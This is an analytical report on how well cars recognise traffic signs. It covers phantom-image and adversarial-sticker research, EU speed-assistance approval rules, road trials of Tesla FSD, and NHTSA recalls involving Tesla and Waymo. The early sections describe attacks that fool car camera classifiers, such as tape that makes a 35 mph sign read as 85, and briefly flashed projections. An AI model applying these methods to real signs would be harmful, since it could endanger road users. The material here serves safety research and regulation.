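Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a WIRED article, reports that a phantom image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably tricked the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye device. The researchers' own page gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla too, perhaps because a shorter flash worked only some of the time. A camera recording 30 frames a second would capture about four frames in an eighth of a second. A car that decides by majority vote over a long approach would ignore those four frames, but a car that stores the first confident reading could act on them.

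Both companies disputed that this was a fault. The researchers told Threatpost, for *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, that Mobileye said its system had seen an image of a street sign and was right to accept it. Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign function. That was a fair objection to the early stop-sign demonstration, which the team then left out of its paper, but the same car had also braked for a projected pedestrian without that function. Tesla later told the team that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. The billboard trick worked on both HW3, then Tesla's latest hardware, and its predecessor.

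Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would have defeated the attack because it measures distance and does not register pictures. A car could require lidar to find a solid plate where the camera detects a sign. Ben Nassi replied that if a car ignores anything its other sensors don't confirm, it will have some accidents as a result. His team's alternative uses only the camera, with four small networks that assess the light, surface, depth and surroundings of a supposed object. Together they caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

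### Limits that the car misreads

Wang and colleagues did not test a third kind of attack, which makes a car read one sign as another. They point out that the effect of memory on this attack would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the car displays the speed limit it read last; otherwise, it displays the one it read first. The 2017 block stickers misled both classifiers from a distance but failed within about five feet, so stickers with that pattern would fool a car that keeps its first reading but not one that keeps its last.

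For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman trained two networks of the multi-scale design on GTSRB's eight speed limits. They chose speed limits because most cars then on sale recognised no other signs. They altered the signs only in shades of grey, so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage. They expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool a system they knew nothing about, but they report that some consistently fooled a real car as it drove by.

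*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (McAfee, 2020) describes the best-known test. The security company computed stickers that made its own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign. Four of them also made the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop, but it persisted. Eventually, a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was enough to cause it.

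That result is weak evidence about transfer, because a person could work out without a neural network that a 3 with a longer bar looks more like an 8. It is better evidence that the EyeQ3 relied on a few strokes of the digit and had no effective check on implausible readings. Comparing the reading with a map that listed 35 could have caught the error.

When the driver double-tapped a lever, the Tesla's cruise control adopted the misread limit and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. McAfee says its driver braked well before the car reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that two cars sped up by 50 mph, which is wrong according to McAfee's own account. At a gentle 1.5 m/s², gaining 50 mph would take about 15 seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to intervene.

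Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could fool a person too, that it did not regard this as an attack, and that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, which would also use maps and other data. On the first point, McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape. Asking drivers to read the sign from a moving car would easily settle the disagreement. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

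Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix that generation of hardware. McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which read the sign correctly, though McAfee calls this testing very limited. Tesla's newest cars at the time had no Mobileye camera and did not seem to read signs. The 2016 cars still on the road kept the old camera because they could not be upgraded to the newer hardware.

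## Approval tests and road trials of speed-limit recognition

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, an approval authority must confirm that the car's intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can determine the speed limit. The official test uses ordinary signs in good condition, which are easier to read than the altered signs in the previous experiments. Road trials in 2026 showed that a car can meet the official standard and still display the wrong limit after one in four speed-limit changes.

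### What the regulation requires

The requirements in Annex I of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) let a manufacturer choose whether its system warns a driver who exceeds the speed limit or reduces the engine's power.

The system must determine the limit on a numerical speed-limit sign no later than two seconds after the car passes it. In two seconds, a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h. If the system uses a warning sound, it can wait another three seconds when the car is at least 30% over the limit, or another six when it is only slightly over. A driver who enters a 30 km/h zone at a steady 50 km/h may therefore not hear the warning until the car is 69 metres past the sign. That is still soon enough to alert a driver who missed the sign.

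This duty applies only to signs that are in good condition and clearly visible. A sign's design, size and position must meet national standards. It must have no significant damage that affects its appearance, such as fading, bending or vandalism, and nothing may cover any part of it. The car must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. A strip of black tape like the one in McAfee's test would probably count as vandalism, so a car that misread such a sign could still be approved.

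To test recognition, an independent technical service puts up at least three different numerical signs, including an electronic one, in places where the car's map does not list them. The car has to read all three, which shows that it can deal with temporary signs at roadworks. With only three signs, a car that reads 80% of such signs correctly would still pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). For the other numerical signs in the EU's catalogue, the manufacturer can submit documents instead. A similar test covers signs that change the limit without stating a new one, such as a crossed-out number.

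### The 400-kilometre drive

The main test is a 400 km drive on public roads. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways (including other dual carriageways) must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% of the drive must be in darkness. The score is the share of the distance for which the system has the correct limit:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

A car passes if it scores at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. It can therefore have the wrong limit for up to 40 km of the 400 km route. If 100 km of the route is urban, up to 20 km of those errors can be on urban roads. If 15 km of the urban roads are in 30 km/h zones, a car could have the wrong limit in every one of those zones and still pass.

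The rules are lenient in other ways too. The manufacturer helps choose the route, although the regulation forbids an extreme choice, and the technical service may accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test. The system does not have to account for limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or a trailer, and the distance counts as correct if it uses the limit that most commonly applies there. These allowances make the test practical, but a driver who compared the display with the limit in force could find more errors than the score reflects.

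In the regulation's preamble, the European Commission describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" because signs may be missing, damaged or badly placed. The Commission did not want to require systems to interpret speed limits better than an average driver can, and it encouraged governments to put up clearer signs. It also wanted a numerical sign on the road to take precedence over any other information in the car.

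For approval, the manufacturer must also ensure that the system does not become less reliable for 14 years after the car is built, and must offer free map updates at least once a year for the first seven years. The updates should prevent some errors caused by old map data, if owners install them.

### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research drove three cars on many kinds of British roads for more than three weeks, covering just over 4,500 miles. It calculated the official distance-based score and checked whether each car displayed the correct limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express reported the results in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, and its reporter joined part of the test.

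| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy | Changes with the wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | about 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | about 1 in 10 |

The two scores can differ this much because most errors do not last long. Suppose a car drives 100 km and the limit changes 20 times. The car misses five of the changes and displays the wrong limit for 1.5 km after each, or 7.5 km in total. It scores 92.5% by distance but only 75% by limit changes, since it got 15 of the 20 right.

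Comparing the two scores also gives a rough idea of how long each car's errors lasted. In the example, 7.5% of the distance and 25% of the changes were wrong. Dividing 7.5 by 25 gives 0.3, so the average error lasted 0.3 times the average distance between changes (1.5 km out of 5 km). The same calculation gives about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and a ninth for the Tesla. The Tesla missed more changes than the BMW, but either corrected itself sooner or made more of its errors on short stretches. These estimates assume that every error began with a missed change, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

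Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and with country roads where its map data was poorer. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low. The BMW's were much larger, so the car with the best score could produce some of the most dangerous readings. Some readings in the trial were of limits that do not exist, such as 100 mph, which Thatcham wants carmakers to filter out.

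The differences between the cars are probably real. If each car drove a third of the distance and met 20 changes per 100 km, it would have met about 480 changes. The margin of error on each event-based score would then be three or four percentage points, and the cars are about eight points apart. But the test used only one car of each model, and a software or map update could change its score.

### Choosing between the two measures

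Distance-based accuracy measures how likely the display is to be right at a random point on the journey. It gives more weight to an error that lasts 20 km than to one that lasts 200 metres, which matters for anyone who relies on the display to avoid speeding. Its main weakness is that long motorway stretches, where the limit rarely changes, can raise the score without testing the system much. The 80% minimum for each type of road only partly corrects this.

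Event-based accuracy is a better guide to how often the system will annoy a driver, and to how a car will behave if its cruise control adopts each new limit. However, it gives a brief delay the same weight as an error that lasts 20 km. It can also miss errors that occur between changes in the real limit, such as when a car reads a limit from a sticker on a bus.

A good approval test would use both measures and also record the size of each error. Thatcham wants regulators to add event-based assessment to the existing method, and Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90%. Of the three cars, only the BMW would have passed, by 0.3 percentage points. The Commission could reasonably object that a standard most cars fail would delay a useful feature, and that bad signs cause some errors. These are good reasons for starting with a low threshold in 2021, but weaker reasons for keeping it now that at least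 one car can do better.

An event-based test would also need a longer drive. At 20 changes per 100 km, the official 400 km route would include only 80 changes. A car that got 85% of changes right in the long run would reach 90% by chance on about one such drive in seven. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has begun to check speed-limit information on public roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that these drives cover about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. Over that distance, the same car would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 90%.

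Short tests are much less informative. In November 2026, Auto Express compared driver assistance in seven cars on a 60 km route. The Hungarian news site Infostart reports that the BMW iX3 recognised every speed limit and came first with 39 points out of 41. The Volvo EX60 got 35, the Ford Puma Gen-e and Volkswagen T-Roc 31 each, the Tesla Model Y 28, the Jaecoo 7 15 and the Leapmotor B10 8. These totals also cover features such as lane-keeping, so they don't rank the cars on sign recognition alone. Even the BMW's perfect record on speed limits is weak evidence, because if the route had 12 changes, a car that was right 90% of the time would get them all right on 28% of drives.

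The British government decided in July 2026 to require such systems, which gives Britain its own reason to choose which measure to use. Fleetpoint reports that they had already been compulsory in the UK since July 2024, but the British organisation RoadSafe describes the 2024 rule as a European requirement that had no UK equivalent when it wrote.

### A limit that the car read and then replaced

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and chooses the car's speed while a driver watches. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested it in a new Model 3 over about 400 km from 20 to 22 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*.

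Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the team drove 59 times in total through 29 stretches of dry road with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. The team set the car's speed offset, which lets a driver exceed the limit by a chosen percentage, to zero. It also switched off a function that adapts the maximum speed to the surroundings.

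| Type of road | Stretches tested | Stretches where the car exceeded the limit | Average top speed on those stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h |
| Residential zone, 20 km/h limit | 12 | 5 (42%) | about 26 km/h |

The figure of 44 km/h for the 30 km/h zones is the average of the highest speeds that the car reached, leaving out the 13 stretches where it kept to the limit. Several news reports wrongly gave this figure as the car's average speed, which must have been lower over all 29 stretches.

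The display was wrong more often than the speed, showing an incorrect limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches. In many cases, the car briefly displayed the 30 sign it had just read, then showed 50 as the limit in force and chose its speed accordingly. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the switch to 50 came a few seconds later, without the car passing another sign. A Citroën C3 with conventional sign recognition read every sign on the same stretches correctly, so unclear signs are unlikely to explain the errors.

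The camera and network had classified the sign correctly, but another part of the system then discarded or overruled the reading. The cause could have been an outdated map that listed 50, or software that did not keep a zone limit in force until another sign ended it. The trial could not show which explanation is right. A better classifier would not have helped, and a test that checked the display only as the car passed the sign could have recorded a success.

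The system did even worse on the trial's six cycle streets, where cars must keep to 30 km/h and may not overtake cyclists. It did not display the correct limit on any of them, and it tried to overtake several times. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) also reports that the car was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

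The trial tested one car on only 29 stretches, so even if they had been chosen at random, the true share on which the car would speed could be anywhere from about 36% to 74%. But a campaign group chose the stretches, and low-speed zones are probably harder for the system than most roads. The trial is therefore good evidence that the fault was common in Brussels, but weak evidence of how often FSD speeds in general.

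### What Tesla and the authorities replied

Neither Tesla nor RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved the system, responded to Reuters about the trial, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, Tesla asks for permission for the car to exceed the detected limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

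To support this request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic, and in 99.9% of cases it was no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

Those figures do not refute the Belgian findings. If "detected limit" means the limit the car applies, a Tesla driving at 44 km/h with a displayed limit of 50 is not exceeding it, so Tesla's sample would leave that case out. Matching other traffic does not explain the speeding either. When the car had a clear road ahead in marked 30 km/h zones, it exceeded the limit on 59% of stretches, slightly more than in the trial as a whole.

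Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities and reports that it passed 196 of 199 tests on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority. The Belgian team found speeding in 5 of 12 similar zones. Different scoring could explain much of this gap. Tesla counted a test as passed if its safety driver did not need to intervene, and a driver may well let a car continue at 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone.

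Tesla reported in September that its European customers had 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than when driving manually, over 100 million km in five countries. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* points out that no independent body had audited the figures. Drivers also choose when to use the system, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. Even if FSD does prevent crashes overall, it could still be poor at determining speed limits.

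The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, told Reuters that the system keeps learning from new information and that the driver remains entirely responsible. The driver is responsible in law, but driver supervision is a poor safeguard against this fault, because a driver who missed the 30 sign would check the limit on the display and see 50.

RDW had defended its approval in June, before the trial. According to AutoWeek's *RDW over Tesla FSD Supervised*, it said it had spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests and had required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It also said that about 40,000 cars had driven some 24 million km in the Netherlands without relevant incidents. Driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would probably not appear in such a record unless it led to a crash or a complaint.

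### The European vote

The Dutch approval rests on an exemption for new technology that does not fit existing rules, and other countries can choose to recognise the approval. Extending it to the whole EU requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reports that Tesla had suggested a vote could take place on 6 October 2026, but the committee scheduled only a 25-minute discussion for that day.

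Speeding was one of the main objections to approving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed the limit, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. France objected that a car could do 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic did. Germany's transport minister backed approval in early October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), and Tesla agreed to several changes.

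RDW approved those changes in November. The maximum speed offset fell from 50% to 10%, and the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to Autoblog.nl's *RDW pakt Tesla FSD hard aan*. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The new cap at least partly addresses the French and Swedish objection to deliberate speeding. It does not address the Belgian finding, because the team had already set the offset to zero. If the car treats a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone, a driver who selects the full 10% offset allows it to drive at 55 km/h.

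On 4 December, France's transport minister said that France would vote for EU-level approval on 15 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). French support makes approval much more likely but does not guarantee it. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

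### Why drivers switch it off

A driver may switch off the whole intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system or only its warnings, but it must come back on every time the car starts, so a driver who dislikes the warnings has to switch them off again on every trip. The regulation does not limit how many steps switching the system off can take, but switching it back on must not take more.

False warnings give drivers a good reason to do so. Suppose a driver meets 20 changes of limit a day in a car that gets a quarter of them wrong. In perhaps half of these five errors, the limit shown is too low, which can set off two or three false warnings. In the others it is too high, so the system may stay silent when it should warn. If this driver speeds only once a day, most of the warnings will be false and the system will be of little use. A driver who speeds ten times a day would get mostly correct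 warnings and could benefit more from them, but may find them irritating.

Al-Ani told Auto Express that people turn the system off because of inaccurate readings. This is plausible, but he did not say how many do. British research is consistent with this. *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* reports that many of the drivers interviewed were positive about ISA but wanted accurate limits and the ability to override it. The road-safety charity Brake also found a considerable gap between the availability and use of assistance systems, and called for designs that do not annoy drivers.

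Much better data should exist, because the regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of time or distance their cars are driven with ISA on and off, how often drivers observe or override the limit it gives, and how long they wait before switching it off. Approval authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. The regulation does not require anyone to publish them.

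Even complete figures would not show whether a driver who exceeds a displayed limit of 30 is speeding or knows that the real limit is 50, because the reports do not have to include the correct limit. Combining the reports with accuracy tests would help. If drivers switched the system off much more often in cars like the MG than in cars like the BMW, false warnings would be a likely cause.

### Whether speed assistance prevents crashes

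ISA could reduce serious crashes by up to 30%, according to RoadSafe. The actual reduction depends on what the system does and whether drivers leave it on. If a system prevented 30% of serious crashes when active, but drivers used it for only half of their driving, the reduction would be about 15%. It would probably be smaller than that, because people who intend to speed have the most reason to switch it off.

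Accurate warnings are most likely to help people who speed by accident, for example because they press the accelerator slightly too hard, forget to slow down at the edge of a village, or think the limit is higher than it is. Warnings have much less effect on drivers who know the limit and choose to ignore it. A system that reduces engine power makes deliberate speeding harder, but under EU rules the driver can still override it by pressing the accelerator harder.

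Neither the 90% rule nor Thatcham's event-based score distinguishes speed-limit readings that are too low from those that are too high. Low readings may lead drivers to switch the system off, while high readings confirm the mistake of a driver who has missed the sign.

ISA's effect on real crashes will be difficult to measure. Comparing drivers who leave ISA on with those who switch it off would exaggerate its benefit, since careful drivers are probably more likely to leave it on. Researchers could instead compare similar cars sold shortly before and after July 2024, whether or not their owners left ISA on. They would have to allow for any other safety equipment that carmakers added at the same time, and for older cars that already had a version of ISA.

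## Incident reports, recalls and investigations

Approval tests and road trials measure how often a car identifies the correct speed limit on a chosen route. Official records begin with a crash, a complaint or a traffic ticket, and investigators try to work out what the car did wrong. In the United States, most of these records come from NHTSA, which investigates suspected defects and can press a manufacturer to recall its vehicles. A recall for a software defect often requires only an update that the car downloads.

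The records rarely establish that a car misread a sign. In the two cases with the clearest explanations, the car probably recognised the sign but drove on.

### Stop signs that Teslas rolled through by design

In October 2020, Tesla gave the drivers who were testing the Beta version of FSD a function called "rolling stop". It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's account of the function, filed as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for using it:

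- The driver had enabled it in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

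This is the one of the four kinds of failure in which the system has registered the sign but the car does not comply with it. Better sign recognition would not have helped, because the car had to identify an all-way stop before it could roll through one. The danger lay mainly in the fourth and fifth conditions, because a car that failed to detect a cyclist would also have skipped the stop that might have protected the cyclist.

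Tesla discussed the "rolling stop" function with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla told owners to expect a software update as the remedy from early February. An unofficial copy of NHTSA's data, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), lists the recall as 100% complete.

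A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reports that the software could drive straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely, and that it did not always follow speed limits. The speed-limit complaint is consistent with any of the four failures.

### Traffic violations under Tesla's supervised self-driving

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas equipped with FSD. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Some of the reports describe more than one violation, so the rows below overlap:

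| Alleged violation | Owners' complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing or not properly stopping at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The crash reports exist because of a standing order from NHTSA that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

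Most of these reports, recalls and investigations concern traffic lights and lane markings, not signs. The allegation most clearly related to signs is that some cars tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite wrong-way signs. The complaints do not show whether the cars missed the signs or detected them and turned anyway.

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red. It therefore probably recognised the red light at first, but it could have misread the light later or responded to a signal for another lane. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. The repetition suggests a cause specific to that junction, such as its layout or the car's map of it.

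By 3 December 2025, the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. That day, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This had to include how the software classified the signals and signs, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with map data, the car's planned actions and what the driver was shown.

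Those are the facts needed to tell the four kinds of failure apart. If the log records a correctly classified wrong-way sign and a planned turn into the road, the classifier did not cause the failure. At the time of the letter, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation.

Tesla's answers may never become public. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024 into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust, and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage. In *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Land Line found 55 documents on that investigation's public page, nearly all of which were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

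### Waymo cars and school buses

American school buses carry a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for it and remain stopped. The sign is awkward for driverless cars because maps can't include it and it applies for only a minute or so.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered similar prior incidents highly likely.

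In Austin, Texas, where school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, the school district documented 19 incidents of Waymo robotaxis improperly passing its buses. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about these incidents and asked whether it would stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*).

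Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A version released in August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and it then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car drove on to clear the path. Because the car had responded to the bus's signals before the software gave another rule priority, this again looks like a failure to obey. Waymo reported no collisions and said it had updated every affected car by 17 November.

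The violations continued, and at least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

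The software was uncertain enough to ask for help, as a designer would want, and the person who checked made the misreading. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

How many such incidents there have been depends on who is counting:

| When | Count |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district |
| December 2025 | 12 citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault |
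| January 2026 | 23 incidents in Austin, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025 |
| November 2026 | Total confidential in NHTSA's new file |

The January figures come from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). If any of the Atlanta incidents predate the August software, the fault described in Waymo's recall report cannot have caused them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether an earlier Waymo recall had fixed the vehicles' school bus safety violations. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the recall's software update, but the agency kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software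 Fix* (2026). If the total includes the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report, all from before the update was complete, at least 13 incidents came after it. In January, CBS News knew of at least four, so the others either happened later or were not yet public.

Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging if true, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The query is still open. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so it should finish in early 2027.

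### Closed ramps and school zones in 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a Waymo recall from July 2026, is the clearest record of unrecognised signs. In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars "did not recognize" signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The report lists no collisions.

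The Phoenix events fit either a missed sign or a misread one. The Bay Area events are harder to classify because Waymo attributes them to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and driven in anyway.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car if it may be in one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures in advance, so the car has a second source of information if it misses the sign. The Albanian news site Albeu reports that California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November because cars had entered closed sections (*SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve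 shkollorë*, 2026). The department would need to confirm a ban of that size.

In a much smaller case, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA in September 2026 to investigate Tesla's Robotaxis for exceeding posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 of these Robotaxis, and lists four reports and no crashes. The agency opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition.

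The petition's evidence was three links to video footage. Video can show that a car passed a sign too fast, but not why. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, so the software might have recognized the sign correctly but wrongly treated the limit as inactive.

NHTSA is also examining whether a Waymo car kept to posted limits before it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo attributed the collision to the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, not to a misread sign, and said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The fact that the investigation covers speed limits is not evidence that the car got one wrong.

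None of these recalls concerns a car misreading the number on a sign or braking for a limit that did not apply. Such errors could easily go unrecorded. An owner whose car brakes suddenly on a clear road cannot know that a number on a lorry caused it, and after a rear-end collision the police will mostly focus on the driver behind.

### Crashes caused by altered signs

The recall reports on rolling stops, school buses and freeway closures don't mention deliberately altered signs, and neither does the document that opened the investigation into Tesla's traffic violations. But these records cover only a few cases. A systematic search for attacks would have to include police reports, court files and the thousands of crash reports that companies have sent to NHTSA.

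Even if such a search found nothing, that would be weak evidence that no attack had ever caused a crash. To identify such a crash, someone would have to examine the sign before anyone cleaned or replaced it, and then compare it with the car's log. NHTSA told Tesla to detail in its crash timelines how the software classified signs, but did not ask for the signs' physical condition. If a supervised car ran an altered stop sign, the police would probably record that the driver had failed to stop.

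As a hypothetical example, if altered signs caused ten crashes a year and investigators recognised the cause in 5% of them, there would be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of no identified case in a given year. With 200 crashes a year, the chance would be well under one in a thousand. A year with no identified cases could therefore rule out widespread attacks but not a few isolated ones.

Attacks are also probably rare, because removing a stop sign is easier and most of Wang and colleagues' stickers failed on production cars.

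### What incident counts leave out

The 58 incidents in the FSD investigation amount to one for every 50,000 cars, but this ratio is nearly meaningless as a failure rate. Many of those cars may seldom use the software, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many signs and lights the cars handled correctly. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD on and off, though mileage is also a crude measure.

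The Waymo case shows how crude such rates are. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles between 25 September and 14 November 2025, the period covered by the 12 citations. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, but hardly any of those miles involved a stopped school bus. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If that means between 2,000 and 9,000 times, there was one citation per 1,200 to 5,400 encounters, approximately. These rates exclude violations that no camera recorded.

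Peña also told CBS News that Waymo's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That may well be right, but human drivers also make far more trips, so a fair comparison needs to account for how many stopped buses each group encountered in the same city.

Incidents are also easier to detect in some cars than in others. Waymo owns its fleet and monitors it remotely, and cameras on Austin's buses film vehicles that pass them. When a privately owned car rolls through a rural stop sign, there is no public record unless it crashes or its owner complains. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore have more reported incidents than one that does not.

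The largest gap in incident reports is probably the errors that drivers correct. If a supervised car fails to slow for a stop sign and the driver brakes, there is no crash to report, and most drivers will not write to a regulator about it. Speeding that harms nobody, such as the Tesla's in Brussels, usually goes unreported for the same reasons. A driverless car has no driver to correct its mistakes, which is one reason Waymo's errors are much better documented than those of cars with a driver.
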